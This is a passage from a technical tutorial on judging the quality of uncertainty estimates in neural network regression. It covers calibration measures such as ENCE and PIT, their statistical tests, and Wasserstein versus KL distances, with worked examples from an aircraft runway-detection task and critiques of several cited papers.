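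| | Root mean squared error | Inside the 95% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the NLL | 7.4 | 95.1% | 29.6 |
| Constant variance, trained on squared error | 7.4 | 93.2% | 27.0 |

The errors are equal, so the second network's narrower intervals reflect overconfidence rather than greater accuracy. Ethier also checked the shape of the errors by dividing each residual by its predicted standard deviation and measuring asymmetry and tail weight. Both were close to the Gaussian values. However, the share inside the intervals is only an average, so intervals that are too wide on some inputs can offset intervals that are too narrow on others. Measures such as ENCE group the predictions to help reveal these mistakes.

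A baseline makes the NLL easier to interpret. The simplest baseline keeps the network's means and gives every example the same variance, chosen on separate held-out data. For the mix of clear and hazy images, with error variances of 1 and 9, a constant variance of 5 has an expected NLL of 2.22. Predicting both variances correctly lowers it to 1.97. This reduction comes from knowing which images are hazy, and it doesn't depend on the target's units.

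Reporting the NLL after multiplying all the variances by one constant, again chosen on separate data, is also useful because it shows how much of a poor score comes from variances that are too small or too large overall. In the molecular task of Jordahn and colleagues, nearly all of it did. If rescaling barely changes a poor score, the problem is in the mean, in how the variance depends on the input, or in the shape of the distribution. The KL divergence can't distinguish between these problems, and other measures of distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, weight them differently.

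## Measuring calibration for a single output

Calibration measures compare the predicted uncertainty with the errors more directly than the NLL does, so they make faults easier to locate. Calibration has several definitions, some much stricter than others.

### Coverage and quantiles

Under the weakest definition, a network is calibrated at the 95% level if 95% of the targets in the whole test set fall inside its 95% intervals. Its 50% intervals could still be wrong, so a stricter version requires the right coverage at every level. Quantile calibration is slightly stricter still. For every p between 0 and 1, a share p of the targets must fall below the predicted p-quantile, which is the value that the target should fall below with probability p. This rules out errors that fall too often on one side, which can go undetected when only the coverage of central intervals is checked.

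The probability integral transform (PIT) puts all these levels on one scale. It is the predicted probability of a value no greater than the target:

U = F(y) = Φ((y − μ) / σ)

The second form is for a Gaussian prediction. If the network predicts 310 with a variance of 4 and the corner is at 312, then U = Φ(1) = 0.84. Under quantile calibration, the values of U for a test set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat apart from random variation. An overconfident network produces a U-shaped histogram, because too many targets fall in the tails of their predicted distributions. An underconfident network produces a hump in the middle, and a biased mean produces a slope.

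*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) folds the histogram at its midpoint by calculating V = |2U − 1|. A target lies inside the central interval at level λ exactly when V is at most λ, so the share of V values up to 0.95 is the coverage of the 95% intervals. In the example V is 0.68, so the corner lies on the edge of the 68% interval.

### Variance calibration and stricter definitions

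Variance calibration applies to groups of predictions. Among all predictions with a stated variance of v, the average squared residual must equal v:

E[(y − μ)² | predicted variance = v] = v

A cruder check is the mean squared standardised residual, which covers the whole test set at once:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ)² / vᵢ

The average of squared error divided by predicted variance has an expected value of 1 for a variance-calibrated network. A higher value indicates overconfidence on average, and a lower one underconfidence. A value of 1 is weak evidence of calibration by itself, because variances that are too large and too small can cancel out. In an example from Walker and colleagues, one predicted variance is 100 times too large and another is about half as large as it should be. They contribute 0.01 and 1.99, so the average is exactly 1.

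Distribution calibration also covers the shape of the predicted distribution. It requires that, among all inputs with the same predicted distribution, the targets follow that distribution. This implies both variance calibration and quantile calibration, neither of which implies the other.

The strictest requirement is that the predicted distribution be correct at every input. Valentin notes that no finite test set can establish this. When each image has only one target, a tester always has to pool different images.

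The earlier example, an equal mix of clear and hazy images with noise standard deviations of 1 and 3 pixels, shows how these definitions differ. Suppose the predicted means are perfect, haze is equally common at every predicted position, and the network predicts a standard deviation of 2.236 pixels for every image. The predicted variance of 5 matches the average squared residual, so the network is variance-calibrated.

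Its 95% intervals reach 1.96 × 2.236 = 4.38 pixels to each side. For a clear image this is 4.38 standard deviations of the noise, and the intervals contain practically every target. For a hazy image it is only 1.46 standard deviations, and the intervals contain 85.6% of the targets. The table compares this network with three others that have the same means:

| Stated distribution of the error | Clear targets in 95% interval | Hazy targets in 95% interval | All targets | Strictest definition met |
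|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 2.236 | 100.0% | 85.6% | 92.8% | Variance calibration |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 2.518 | 100.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | Coverage at the 95% level |
| Equal mixture of clear and hazy noise | 100.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | Distribution calibration |
| Gaussian, 1 if clear and 3 if hazy | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | Correct at each input |

The network that predicts a standard deviation of 2.518 has the right coverage at 95%, but its variance is 27% too large and its 50% intervals contain 67% of the targets. The network that predicts the mixture has the right shape and variance across all the images, but its predictions don't distinguish clear images from hazy ones.

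### Calculating ENCE

The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), which Levi and colleagues proposed, measures departures from variance calibration. Few predictions share exactly the same variance, so the tester sorts the test examples by predicted variance and divides them into B bins of equal size. For each bin, RMV is the square root of the average predicted variance and RMSE is the square root of the average squared residual. Then

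ENCE = (1/B) Σ |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

Here is the calculation for four bins:

| Average predicted variance | Average squared residual | RMV | RMSE | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 9.00 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.000 |
| 16 | 12.25 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.125 |

The gaps add up to 0.875, so the ENCE is 0.875 / 4 = 0.22, or 22%. This network is overconfident when it predicts a small variance and underconfident when it predicts a large one. The average predicted variance (7.5) and the average squared residual (7.44) are nearly equal, so comparing only these overall averages would barely reveal the problem.

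The network that predicts 2.236 for every image has an ENCE of zero, apart from random variation, because sorting by predicted variance can't separate clear images from hazy ones, so every bin contains the same mix. If the images were sorted by haze instead, the relative gaps would be 0.55 for the clear images and 0.34 for the hazy ones, an average of 45%. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, calls calibration across levels of predicted uncertainty "consistency" and calibration across input features "adaptivity". An ENCE close to zero is evidence only of consistency. Even a useless network can achieve it, such as the one that ignored the image and always predicted a variance of 2,504.

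### When the measures disagree

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, investigated how much the choice of measure matters. They trained groups of five small networks on 16 public datasets and 10 artificial ones, and evaluated the predictions with 13 measures. Six were the NLL, the CRPS, the root mean squared error, sharpness and two scores for intervals and quantiles. The other seven were more specifically about calibration:

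| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of targets inside the 95% intervals, against 95% |
| Coverage width-based criterion | Width of the 95% intervals, with a penalty for low coverage |
| Calibration score | Share of PIT values below p, against p, for several values of p |
| Coverage probability error | Actual coverage against stated coverage, at several levels |
| Quantile calibration error | Actual coverage against stated coverage, in bins of predicted standard deviation |
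| ENCE | Root mean squared error against root mean variance, in bins, as a relative gap |
| Uncertainty calibration error | Mean squared error against mean variance, in bins, as an absolute gap |

The NLL and the CRPS gave similar rankings of the datasets to the root mean squared error, and most of the coverage measures agreed with one another. On the public datasets, the rankings from these two groups of measures were partly reversed, and correlations between measures ranged from strongly positive to moderately negative. Some of this disagreement is expected because the NLL and the CRPS depend on each dataset's noise and units.

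Wibbeke and colleagues also applied four recalibration methods to the networks for the 16 public datasets and compared the measures before and after. Ignoring changes of less than 3%, they found that at least one measure improved and at least one got worse for nearly every combination of dataset and method. A researcher could therefore present almost any of these recalibrations as a success by reporting only a measure that improved.

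To find out which measures were reliable, they simulated calibrated predictions and then introduced errors. They made every standard deviation 10% too small, varied the standard deviations between 10% too small and 10% too large, multiplied every mean by 0.9, or varied both the means and the standard deviations. They repeated the last test 100 times. The coverage width-based criterion was the most stable across datasets, followed closely by ENCE and the uncertainty calibration error. The measures detected miscalibration least often on the two smallest datasets, which had 164 and 206 examples.

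Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE in particular because it covers many levels of uncertainty and, they argue, requires no settings. The coverage width-based criterion looks at one confidence level and requires a penalty strength, which they set to 50. If W is the average interval width divided by the range of the targets, the criterion equals W when coverage is at least 95%, and otherwise

W × (1 + exp(50 × (0.95 − coverage)))

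For the network that predicts 2.236 everywhere, coverage is 92.8%, so the score is four times W. The score also doubles as soon as coverage drops below 95%. A perfectly calibrated network falls below 95% on nearly half of all test sets by chance, so the criterion favours intervals that are slightly too wide.

The 3% threshold also favoured measures that are close to zero for a calibrated network. Making every standard deviation 10% too small raises the expected CRPS by 0.3% and the expected NLL by 0.012, which is 0.6% of the ideal network's 2.11. Both increases in these proper scores are below the threshold, whereas the same error raises ENCE from near zero to about 11%.

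When Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied the predicted means by 0.9, several scores improved, and they counted this as a failure of those scores. But some of the predictions may have become more accurate. The simulated predictions were the targets plus noise, and multiplying such a prediction by 0.9 reduces its expected squared error whenever the target is within about 4.4 noise standard deviations of zero.

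The study makes a good case for reporting more than one measure. Its case for ENCE as the best single measure is weaker, because predicting a constant variance can give an ENCE of zero.

### The number of bins

ENCE requires choosing a number of bins. Pernot showed that, for a calibrated network, ENCE grows in proportion to the square root of that number. This happens because the RMSE of a finite bin never exactly equals its RMV, and ENCE takes the absolute value of each gap, so random positive and negative gaps can't cancel.

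For Gaussian errors, the RMSE of a bin with k examples has a relative standard deviation of about 1/√(2k). The average absolute gap is then about 1/√(πk). With n examples in B bins, k is n/B, and a perfectly calibrated network has an ENCE of roughly √(B / πn):

| Test examples | ENCE with 10 bins | ENCE with 40 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

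Pernot's simulation gave an ENCE of 5% for 5,000 examples in 36 bins, in line with this formula. When a network is badly calibrated, random variation rarely changes the sign of the gap in a bin, so the number of bins matters much less. The problem is greatest for nearly calibrated networks, where an ENCE of 5% may reflect either chance or real miscalibration.

Wibbeke and colleagues repeated their analysis with 7 and 15 bins instead of 10 and found no substantial changes. This is consistent with Pernot. Going from 7 bins to 15 should raise the ENCE of a calibrated network by about 46%, but the networks' ranking can stay the same if all are evaluated with the same number of bins. Comparing ENCE values from papers that used different numbers of bins is much less safe.

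Pernot's remedy is to calculate ENCE for many numbers of bins, B, plot the results against √B and extend a straight line through them to √B = 0. If the network is calibrated, the intercept should be about zero. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) advises keeping at least 30 examples in each bin and leaving out the smallest values of B, where the points often depart from the line.

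For the predicted energies of 13,885 molecules, the network's developers reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins and considered it low. Pernot found that a few very large errors had inflated this figure. The line met the axis at 1.9%, a small miscalibration but more than chance would explain. For two materials datasets, ENCE was roughly 30% and 25% before recalibration. Recalibration reduced it, and the lines for the recalibrated predictions met the axis at 6% and 7%. The points used to fit each line all come from the same residuals, so an ordinary confidence interval for the intercept may be too narrow.

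Simulation provides another reference value. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024) keeps the predicted variances, draws artificial residuals that match them, and calculates the statistic on this simulated, calibrated data. This requires assuming a shape for the residual distribution, and the reference value can change with that assumption.

### Heavy-tailed errors

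Squared residuals are sensitive to extreme values. If the residuals are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian, the average of their squares is unreliable even over a large test set.

*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) compares two checks of average calibration. The first compares the average predicted variance with the average squared residual, and the second compares the mean squared standardised residual with 1. They can disagree even without sampling error. In the table for ENCE above, the average predicted variance and average squared residual differ by less than 1%, but the mean squared standardised residual is about 1.39, which indicates overconfidence. The first check depends mostly on the examples with large variances, where that network was underconfident.

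The two checks led to different conclusions on five of nine published chemistry and materials datasets, and to the same conclusion on only 14 of 33 more. On one of the nine, which contained predicted energies of molecules, the root mean squared error was 26% larger than the root mean variance, but the mean squared standardised residual was 0.97. Dropping the 5% of predictions with the largest variances brought the results of the two checks closer together on this dataset and two others.

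Pernot then simulated 1,000 calibrated datasets of 5,000 examples each and tested them with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test set with replacement to estimate how much a statistic varies. A calibrated dataset should pass the test 95% of the time. When the predicted variances had very heavy tails but the standardised errors were Gaussian, the datasets passed the test based on the mean squared standardised residual about 95% of the time, but passed the comparison of plain averages less than 80% of the time. When the standardised errors themselves had very heavy tails, the pass rate fell to about 65% for both tests.

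Heavy tails can also make a poorly calibrated model pass. In one of the 33 datasets, the mean squared standardised residual was far above 1, but a few outliers made its bootstrap interval so wide that it still included 1.

Pernot expects ENCE to share these problems. Sorting by predicted variance groups similar variances, so their distribution has lighter tails within most bins, but a single extreme residual can still dominate its bin. As a warning sign, Pernot uses a skewness measure based on the difference between the mean and the median. This measure is about 0.64 for squared Gaussian errors, and neither check is reliable when it exceeds 0.8. The mean squared standardised residual is still better for average calibration because dividing by the predicted variance often removes part of the tail.

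### Checking calibration without bins

Grouping by the input itself would separate the clear images from the hazy ones, but the tester has to choose the groups. Walker, Klaus and colleagues, in *Local Modified Cramér–von Mises Distance for Uncertainty Calibration Assessment in Regression*, replace the groups with smooth weights. The tester picks an input, and test examples near it count more than distant ones. The method blurs both the observed targets and the predicted distributions, squares the difference between them, and adds up the results over a range of blurring widths. The total measures miscalibration around that input.

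The method was tested on a simulated problem with two inputs and 3,000 test points, where the true distribution was known everywhere. The training data had a gap in the middle of the input space, and some test points lay outside the training range. With a maximum input width of 0.5, the rank correlation between the new measure and the true error of the predicted distribution was 0.73. With a maximum width of 0.1, it rose to 0.905.

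The team's earlier method, which calculates the uncertainty calibration error with weights around each input, reached 0.900, and the confidence intervals of the two results overlap. The new method avoids fixed regions, but the tester still has to choose a width that is small enough not to hide local faults and large enough to include sufficient nearby examples. The new method needs an additional penalty near the edges of the data, where the distance would otherwise shrink towards zero. Choosing a width would be harder for images, because two similar images can be far apart when each pixel counts as a separate input.

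### Miscalibration or chance

Even when a network is calibrated, its 95% intervals almost never cover exactly 95% of a real test set. Valentin uses a hypothesis test to decide whether a deviation is too large to be chance. The tester chooses a metric, a hypothesis about what counts as acceptable, and a test with a known false alarm rate.

The simplest test counts the targets that fall outside their 95% intervals. If the network is calibrated and the images are independent, this number follows a binomial distribution. With 100 images, the expected number of misses is 5. Nine or more misses occur 6% of the time and ten or more occur 3% of the time, so a test for overconfidence with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% rejects the network only if there are ten or more. Coverage of 91% on 100 images, which is nine misses, is therefore compatible with calibrated 95% intervals.

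A thousand video frames from ten landings contain much less information than a thousand separate landings, so treating the frames as independent makes false alarms more likely.

How many examples a test needs depends on the size of the error it should detect. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and their standard deviation is a fraction ε larger than the network states. The mean squared standardised residual is then about 1 + 2ε, and it has a standard error of about √(2/n). Dividing the excess, 2ε, by the standard error gives Valentin's rule that the deviation amounts to ε√(2n) standard errors. An 80% chance of detection, with a 5% rate of false alarms in either direction, requires about 2.8 standard errors:

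| Error in the stated standard deviation | Test examples needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100 |
| 10% | 390 |
| 5% | 1,600 |
| 1% | 39,000 |

Counting the targets that fall outside their intervals is less efficient because it ignores how far each target lies from its interval. Detecting a 10% error from the coverage of 95% intervals takes about 700 examples instead of 390.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues calculated four measures on test sets of 8 to 65,536 examples from one artificial dataset. All four stabilized beyond about 1,000 examples. The calibration score was the most stable, and the NLL was less stable. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend at least 500 to 1,000 examples, with about 100 in each bin. By the rule above, 100 examples in a bin are enough to detect an error of about 20%, but not one of 5%.

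### Testing all levels at once

Testing coverage at several levels raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. Coverage tests overlap, since a target inside the 80% interval is also inside the 90% interval, so the correction is stricter than necessary here.

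The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles all levels together. It takes the largest gap between the actual and stated coverage and compares it with

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

where α is the false-alarm rate. At α = 5% the limit is 0.136 for 100 examples and 0.071 for 365. A version that looks only for coverage below the stated level has slightly lower limits, 0.122 and 0.064.

Valentin argues for such one-sided tests because overconfidence endangers an aircraft, while underconfidence only makes its decisions more cautious. When a network fails the test, increasing all its variances until it passes is safe but reduces sharpness.

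Valentin applied several tests to 365 daily forecasts of the maximum temperature at a weather station. A two-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the ordinary PIT rejected the forecasts (p = 0.001). The forecast mean was slightly biased. A one-sided test on the folded PIT accepted the same forecasts because their intervals were wide enough overall. Separate one-sided tests of 18 coverage levels rejected them because coverage was too low at several high levels.

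The last two results differ because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test allows the same gap between nominal and observed coverage at every level. With 365 forecasts, 95% intervals can pass the one-sided version with coverage as low as 88.6%. They need coverage of at least about 91.5% to pass a binomial test at that level, even after correction for 18 tests. Valentin presents the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as more powerful. That is true for errors that affect the middle levels, but the test is less sensitive at the high levels, which matter most for safety.

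The network that predicts a standard deviation of 2.236 for every image has 50% intervals that contain 63% of the targets and 95% intervals that contain 92.8%. Its largest excess of coverage is 0.13, so the two-sided test on the folded PIT would often reject it with little more than 100 images. Its largest shortfall is only 0.023, below the one-sided limit of 0.039 for 1,000 images, so the one-sided test would usually pass it as safe at that sample size, although its 95% intervals miss one hazy target in seven. Counting misses at the 95% level would work better, since 1,000 images should give about 72 misses instead of the 50 expected with correct coverage.

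A more direct solution is to test the clear and hazy images separately. Valentin recommends running the tests within bins of predicted variance, where the Bonferroni correction loses little power because the bins share no examples. For this network, the bins have to be based on the input because the network predicts the same variance for every image.

The one-sided test on the folded PIT misses small biases but detects large ones, although Valentin also describes it as effectively blind to bias. If the stated standard deviation matches the noise but the mean is off by one standard deviation, the 95% intervals contain 83% of the targets. The largest shortfall in coverage over all levels is about 0.21, well above the test's limit for 100 examples.

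### Tolerances and continuous monitoring

With enough data, every real network fails a test of exact calibration, because none is perfectly calibrated. An error of 0.1% in the standard deviation is harmless in practice but detectable with a few million examples. Valentin proposes stating in advance how large a shortfall is acceptable, typically between 1 and 5 percentage points of coverage, and rejecting the network only if there is evidence of a larger one. With a tolerance of 2 points, the temperature forecasts passed the coverage tests they had failed before.

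An ordinary test also requires a fixed number of examples, so checking the result every day and stopping at the first failure will raise too many false alarms. Valentin recommends monitoring a system in use with e-values, which give a running measure of the evidence against calibration.

Suppose the monitor tests whether 90% intervals contain 90% of the targets or only 80%. The score starts at 1. Each target inside its interval multiplies the score by 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89, and each miss multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. For a calibrated forecaster, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The probability that a calibrated forecaster's score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks it.

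On the temperature forecasts, Valentin's running score for the 90% intervals rose above 20 between day 100 and day 150, after a run of misses, and later fell. A monitor with a threshold of 20 would have raised an alarm at the first crossing, months before the year's data were complete.

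## Measuring the distance to the true distribution with the Wasserstein metric

Calibration measures pool data across inputs because a test set usually has only one target per input. In a simulation, the true distribution at every input is known, so an evaluator can compare the predicted distribution with it directly. The KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance both measure the difference, but they often rank the sizes of errors differently.

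### Moving one distribution onto another

In 1781 the mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth with the least effort into a pit of equal volume but different shape. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, describe the Wasserstein distance as the modern version of this problem, with probability in place of earth. For the 2-Wasserstein distance, the effort of moving a piece of probability is its size times the square of the distance it travels.

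Suppose a network gives the runway corner a 50% chance of being at 310 pixels and a 50% chance of being at 312, when the true distribution has equal chances of 311 and 315. Moving the probability at 310 to 311 and the probability at 312 to 315 gives a mean squared movement of ½ × 1² + ½ × 3² = 5. Moving 310 to 315 and 312 to 311 instead gives 13. The squared Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible mean squared movement, 5, so the distance is √5 ≈ 2.24 pixels.

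With one output, the cheapest plan always keeps the probability in order. The lowest tenth of one distribution moves to the lowest tenth of the other, and so on upwards. For a predicted Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a true one with mean m and standard deviation s, this gives

W₂² = (μ − m)² + (σ − s)²

With several outputs, a predicted covariance Σ and a true covariance S, the formula becomes

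W₂² = |μ − m|² + tr[Σ + S − 2(S^½ Σ S^½)^½]

where S^½ is the matrix square root of S, the symmetric positive definite matrix that gives S when multiplied by itself. The first term depends only on the means and the second only on the covariances. The square root of the second term is called the Bures distance. *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* (2024) extends the same split to distributions of any shape with finite variances.

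An evaluator can therefore report the two errors separately. The table does this for the runway corner, whose true covariance matrix has variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1.2:

| Fault in the prediction | Mean part | Covariance part | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean off by (2, 1) | 5 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Covariance matrix 4 times too large | 0 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Covariance matrix 4 times too small | 0 | 1.25 | 1.61 |
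| Correlation set to zero | 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The first two faults have the same total Wasserstein distance and almost the same KL divergence, but they differ in how the distance splits between the mean and the covariance. The KL divergence also has a term for the mean, but that term divides the error by the predicted covariance, so a network can shrink the term by predicting too large a covariance. The mean part of the Wasserstein distance doesn't depend on the covariance.

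Some papers, including Shukla et al. (2025) and Tiomoko and Couillet's *Random Matrix-Improved Estimation of the Wasserstein Distance between two Centered Gaussian Distributions* (2019), report the squared Wasserstein distance as the distance. A reported distance of 5 may therefore be a squared value of 5 square pixels, which corresponds to a distance of 2.24 pixels.

### Why it disagrees with the KL divergence

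Two one-dimensional cases show how far apart the measures can be. The predicted mean is correct in both:

| True standard deviation | Stated standard deviation | Squared Wasserstein distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0081 | 47 |
| 11 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |

The Wasserstein distance depends on the difference between the standard deviations, while the KL divergence depends on their ratio. The first network is overconfident by a factor of ten, which gives it a very large KL divergence, but its standard deviation is off by only 0.09. The second network's standard deviation is off by 1 unit, though that is less than a tenth of the true value.

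This is partly because the squared Wasserstein distance depends on units and the KL divergence does not. If the first case is in metres, converting it to millimetres multiplies the squared Wasserstein distance by a million, to 8,100, and leaves the KL divergence at 47. A squared distance summed over a position in metres and an angle in degrees has no clear meaning, because changing either unit changes their relative weight. Dividing every output by a fixed scale, such as its standard deviation over the training data, removes the dependence on units, but the choice of scale still determines how much each output counts.

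The Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence can disagree even when all outputs have the same units. Suppose one covariance matrix contains both cases. Along the long axis of its ellipse, the true standard deviation is 11 pixels and the predicted one is 10. Along the short axis, the true standard deviation is 0.1 pixels and the predicted one is 0.01. More than 99% of the squared Wasserstein distance comes from the long axis, and more than 99% of the KL divergence comes from the short one. The Wasserstein distance can therefore be small even if the predicted covariance is badly wrong in a direction with little variance. Such directions arise whenever outputs are strongly correlated, like the two air pressures in Yi and Seo's weather model.

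The Wasserstein distance also limits the penalty for overconfidence. If the true standard deviation is 2, a network that predicts 0 and a network that predicts 4 both have a squared distance of 4. The KL divergence is infinite for the prediction of 0 and 0.32 for the prediction of 4.

In the earlier example of the aircraft's sensor, where the network's errors had a variance of 4, a stated variance of 0.25 ruined the combined estimate and one of 64 did almost no harm. The squared Wasserstein distances are 2.25 and 36, so by this measure the nearly harmless error is 16 times worse. The KL divergences, 6.1 and 0.9, are in the right order. KL suits any system that divides by the predicted covariance, such as a Kalman filter or a fault detector.

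The Wasserstein distance is better than the KL divergence when the distance between outcomes in physical units matters, for instance when a simulator draws possible positions from the predicted distribution. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, object that KL doesn't account for how close two outcomes are and so can't reward a model that is almost right. If the true and predicted distributions both have a standard deviation of 0.01 pixels and their means are 1 pixel apart, the KL divergence is 5,000. The Wasserstein distance is 1 pixel, which may be all a user needs to know.

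### When the truth is available only as samples

The main limitation of the Gaussian formula is that it requires the true mean and covariance. Outside simulations, an evaluator can only estimate them, using repeated measurements of the same input.

Errors in the estimates add to the distance. Suppose a network predicts the true distribution exactly, with a noise variance of 4, and an evaluator checks it with ten measurements of one input. The average of the ten has a variance of 0.4, and the estimated standard deviation is typically off by almost 0.5. The expected squared distance is then about 0.6, although the true distance is zero.

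The problem grows with the number of outputs. Tiomoko and Couillet simulated two Gaussians with known covariance matrices, drew 1,024 samples from one and 2,048 from the other, and put the sample covariances into the formula. The table gives the squared distance divided by the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | True value | Sample covariances in the formula | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
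| 2 | 0.0110 | 0.0127 | 0.0120 |
| 32 | 0.0233 | 0.0339 | 0.0234 |
| 512 | 0.0241 | 0.1953 | 0.0245 |

At 512 dimensions the simple estimate is eight times too large. The correction uses random matrix theory, which predicts how sampling spreads out the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. The corrected estimate is accurate, but it still needs more samples than dimensions from each distribution.

With a single target per input, the approach breaks down. The only available stand-in for the true distribution is one point, y, and moving a whole predicted Gaussian onto that point costs

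(y − μ)² + σ²

The Wasserstein loss computed from samples is an improper score that rewards a network for predicting zero variance. Bellemare and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. For any fixed number of samples, there is a random quantity for which this loss is lowest when the model predicts one outcome with certainty. They also trained networks to predict a probability distribution over a song's release year, from 1922 to 2011. Minimising the sample-based Wasserstein loss gave much worse results than minimising the Cramér distance, the squared gap between two cumulative distributions. With one target per input, the Cramér distance is the CRPS, which is a proper score.

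### Comparing residuals with their ideal distribution

An evaluator with one target per input can still use the distance by pooling residuals or PIT values across inputs. If every prediction is a correct Gaussian, the standardised residuals (y − μ) / σ follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. Since both ideal distributions are known, the evaluator only needs data to estimate the actual distribution of the residuals or PIT values.

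For the residuals, the evaluator sorts them, subtracts the matching quantiles of the ideal Gaussian, and takes the root mean square of the differences. For the PIT values, the usual choice is the 1-Wasserstein distance, whose cost is the distance moved instead of its square. With one output, it equals the area between the two cumulative curves. The table shows both measures for Gaussian errors with a mean of zero and an unlimited test set:

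| Actual / stated standard deviation | 2-Wasserstein, standardised residuals | 1-Wasserstein, PIT values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.25 |

Neither measure depends on the target's units. The PIT version treats overconfidence and underconfidence by a factor of two the same, but it barely distinguishes overconfidence by a factor of 10 from overconfidence by a factor of 100. The residual version separates those two cases clearly, but it is sensitive to a few extreme residuals.

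Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, measured the PIT version of the distance on 57 tabular datasets. They approximated the area by averaging the gap between actual and stated coverage over evenly spaced levels, then averaged the results over five random splits of the data. One of their models predicted a mixture of Gaussians and was trained with the NLL. They simulated 10,000 results for a perfectly calibrated model on each dataset to find out which distances were larger than chance would explain.

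They conclude that the networks were miscalibrated on a significant number of datasets, but they contradict themselves about how many. They report a p-value of zero for most datasets, meaning that no simulated result was as large as the real one, yet they reject calibration on only 11 of the 57. These statements can't both be right, because a p-value of zero is below any significance threshold.

The simulations were necessary because the datasets differed so much in size. A perfectly calibrated model has an expected distance of about 0.31/√n on n test examples. The smallest dataset had 135 examples, a tenth of them for testing, so the expected distance there is about 0.08. That is nearly as large as the 0.10 produced by a standard deviation that is wrong by a factor of two.

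Like ENCE, the PIT distance is zero for a useless network that always predicts the overall distribution of corner positions.

### Training with a covariance label

Shukla and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance as a training loss. This loss requires a target covariance, so they first ask how best to use a covariance label and then how to construct one.

Shukla and colleagues begin with the KL divergence. If each target is replaced with a Gaussian centred on it, with the label as its covariance, minimising the KL divergence from that Gaussian to the prediction counts the noise twice, because the targets are already scattered around the true mean. If the noise variance is 4 and the label is also 4, the network learns a variance of 8. Shukla and colleagues correct this by halving the two terms that involve the label and the residual. The best covariance is then the average of the label and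 the covariance of the residuals, so a large residual can still dominate it early in training.

The Wasserstein loss avoids this dependence, but its gradient is difficult to compute. The usual way to take a matrix square root is to find the matrix's eigenvectors, the axes of its ellipse, and the gradients of that step can become unstable when two axes have nearly equal lengths. Shukla and colleagues instead minimise an upper bound:

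W₂² ≤ |μ − m|² + ‖Σ^½ − S^½‖²

The last term is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two square roots. The network outputs Σ^½ directly, so training never has to take the square root of a predicted matrix.

The bound follows from a theorem in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (Bhatia, Jain and Lim, 2017). The exact covariance part is the smallest value of ‖S^½ − Σ^½U‖² over all rotations and reflections U. Setting U to the identity gives the bound, so the bound is never smaller than the exact value. They are equal when S and Σ commute, meaning their ellipses can share the same axes.

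For the runway corner with its correlation set to zero, the bound is 0.36 and the exact value is 0.33. The bound is never more than twice the exact value, though it can come close to that for two very thin ellipses with slightly different tilts. It is zero only when the covariances are equal, so it has the right minimum. Shukla and colleagues state on their project page that reducing the bound also reduces the true distance. This isn't guaranteed for every training step, because the two quantities can fall fastest in different directions.

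In training, the observed target replaces the true mean m. The loss is then the squared error of the mean plus the squared error of Σ^½, with no term connecting the two. Training fits the mean as it would with squared error alone, and fits the covariance only to its label. This keeps a wrong variance from slowing the fit of the mean and a large residual from disturbing the variance, but the results depend on the quality of the labels.

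### Labels from neighbours

Shukla and colleagues give each training input a covariance label, which they call a pseudo-label. They find the inputs nearest to it by Mahalanobis distance, using the covariance of all the inputs, and take ten neighbours per output, counting the input itself. They then calculate a weighted mean and a weighted covariance of the neighbours' targets, and use the weighted covariance as the pseudo-label.

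The text and the project page both say that nearer neighbours count more, but the printed algorithm gives them less weight. It passes the distances through a softmax, which exponentiates each one and divides by the total, so larger distances get larger weights. For example, distances of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The algorithm presumably should have a minus sign in front of the distances, which would reverse the order. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should add it.

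The labels include variation in the true mean between neighbours as well as noise. If the true corner positions of the neighbours are spread evenly over 6 pixels, they add 6²/12 = 3 to the variance. A noise variance of 4 then gives a label of about 7, and a noise variance of 0.25 gives a label of about 3.25, which is 13 times the true value. If both coordinates of the corner rise together across the neighbourhood, the label also contains a correlation that the noise doesn't have.

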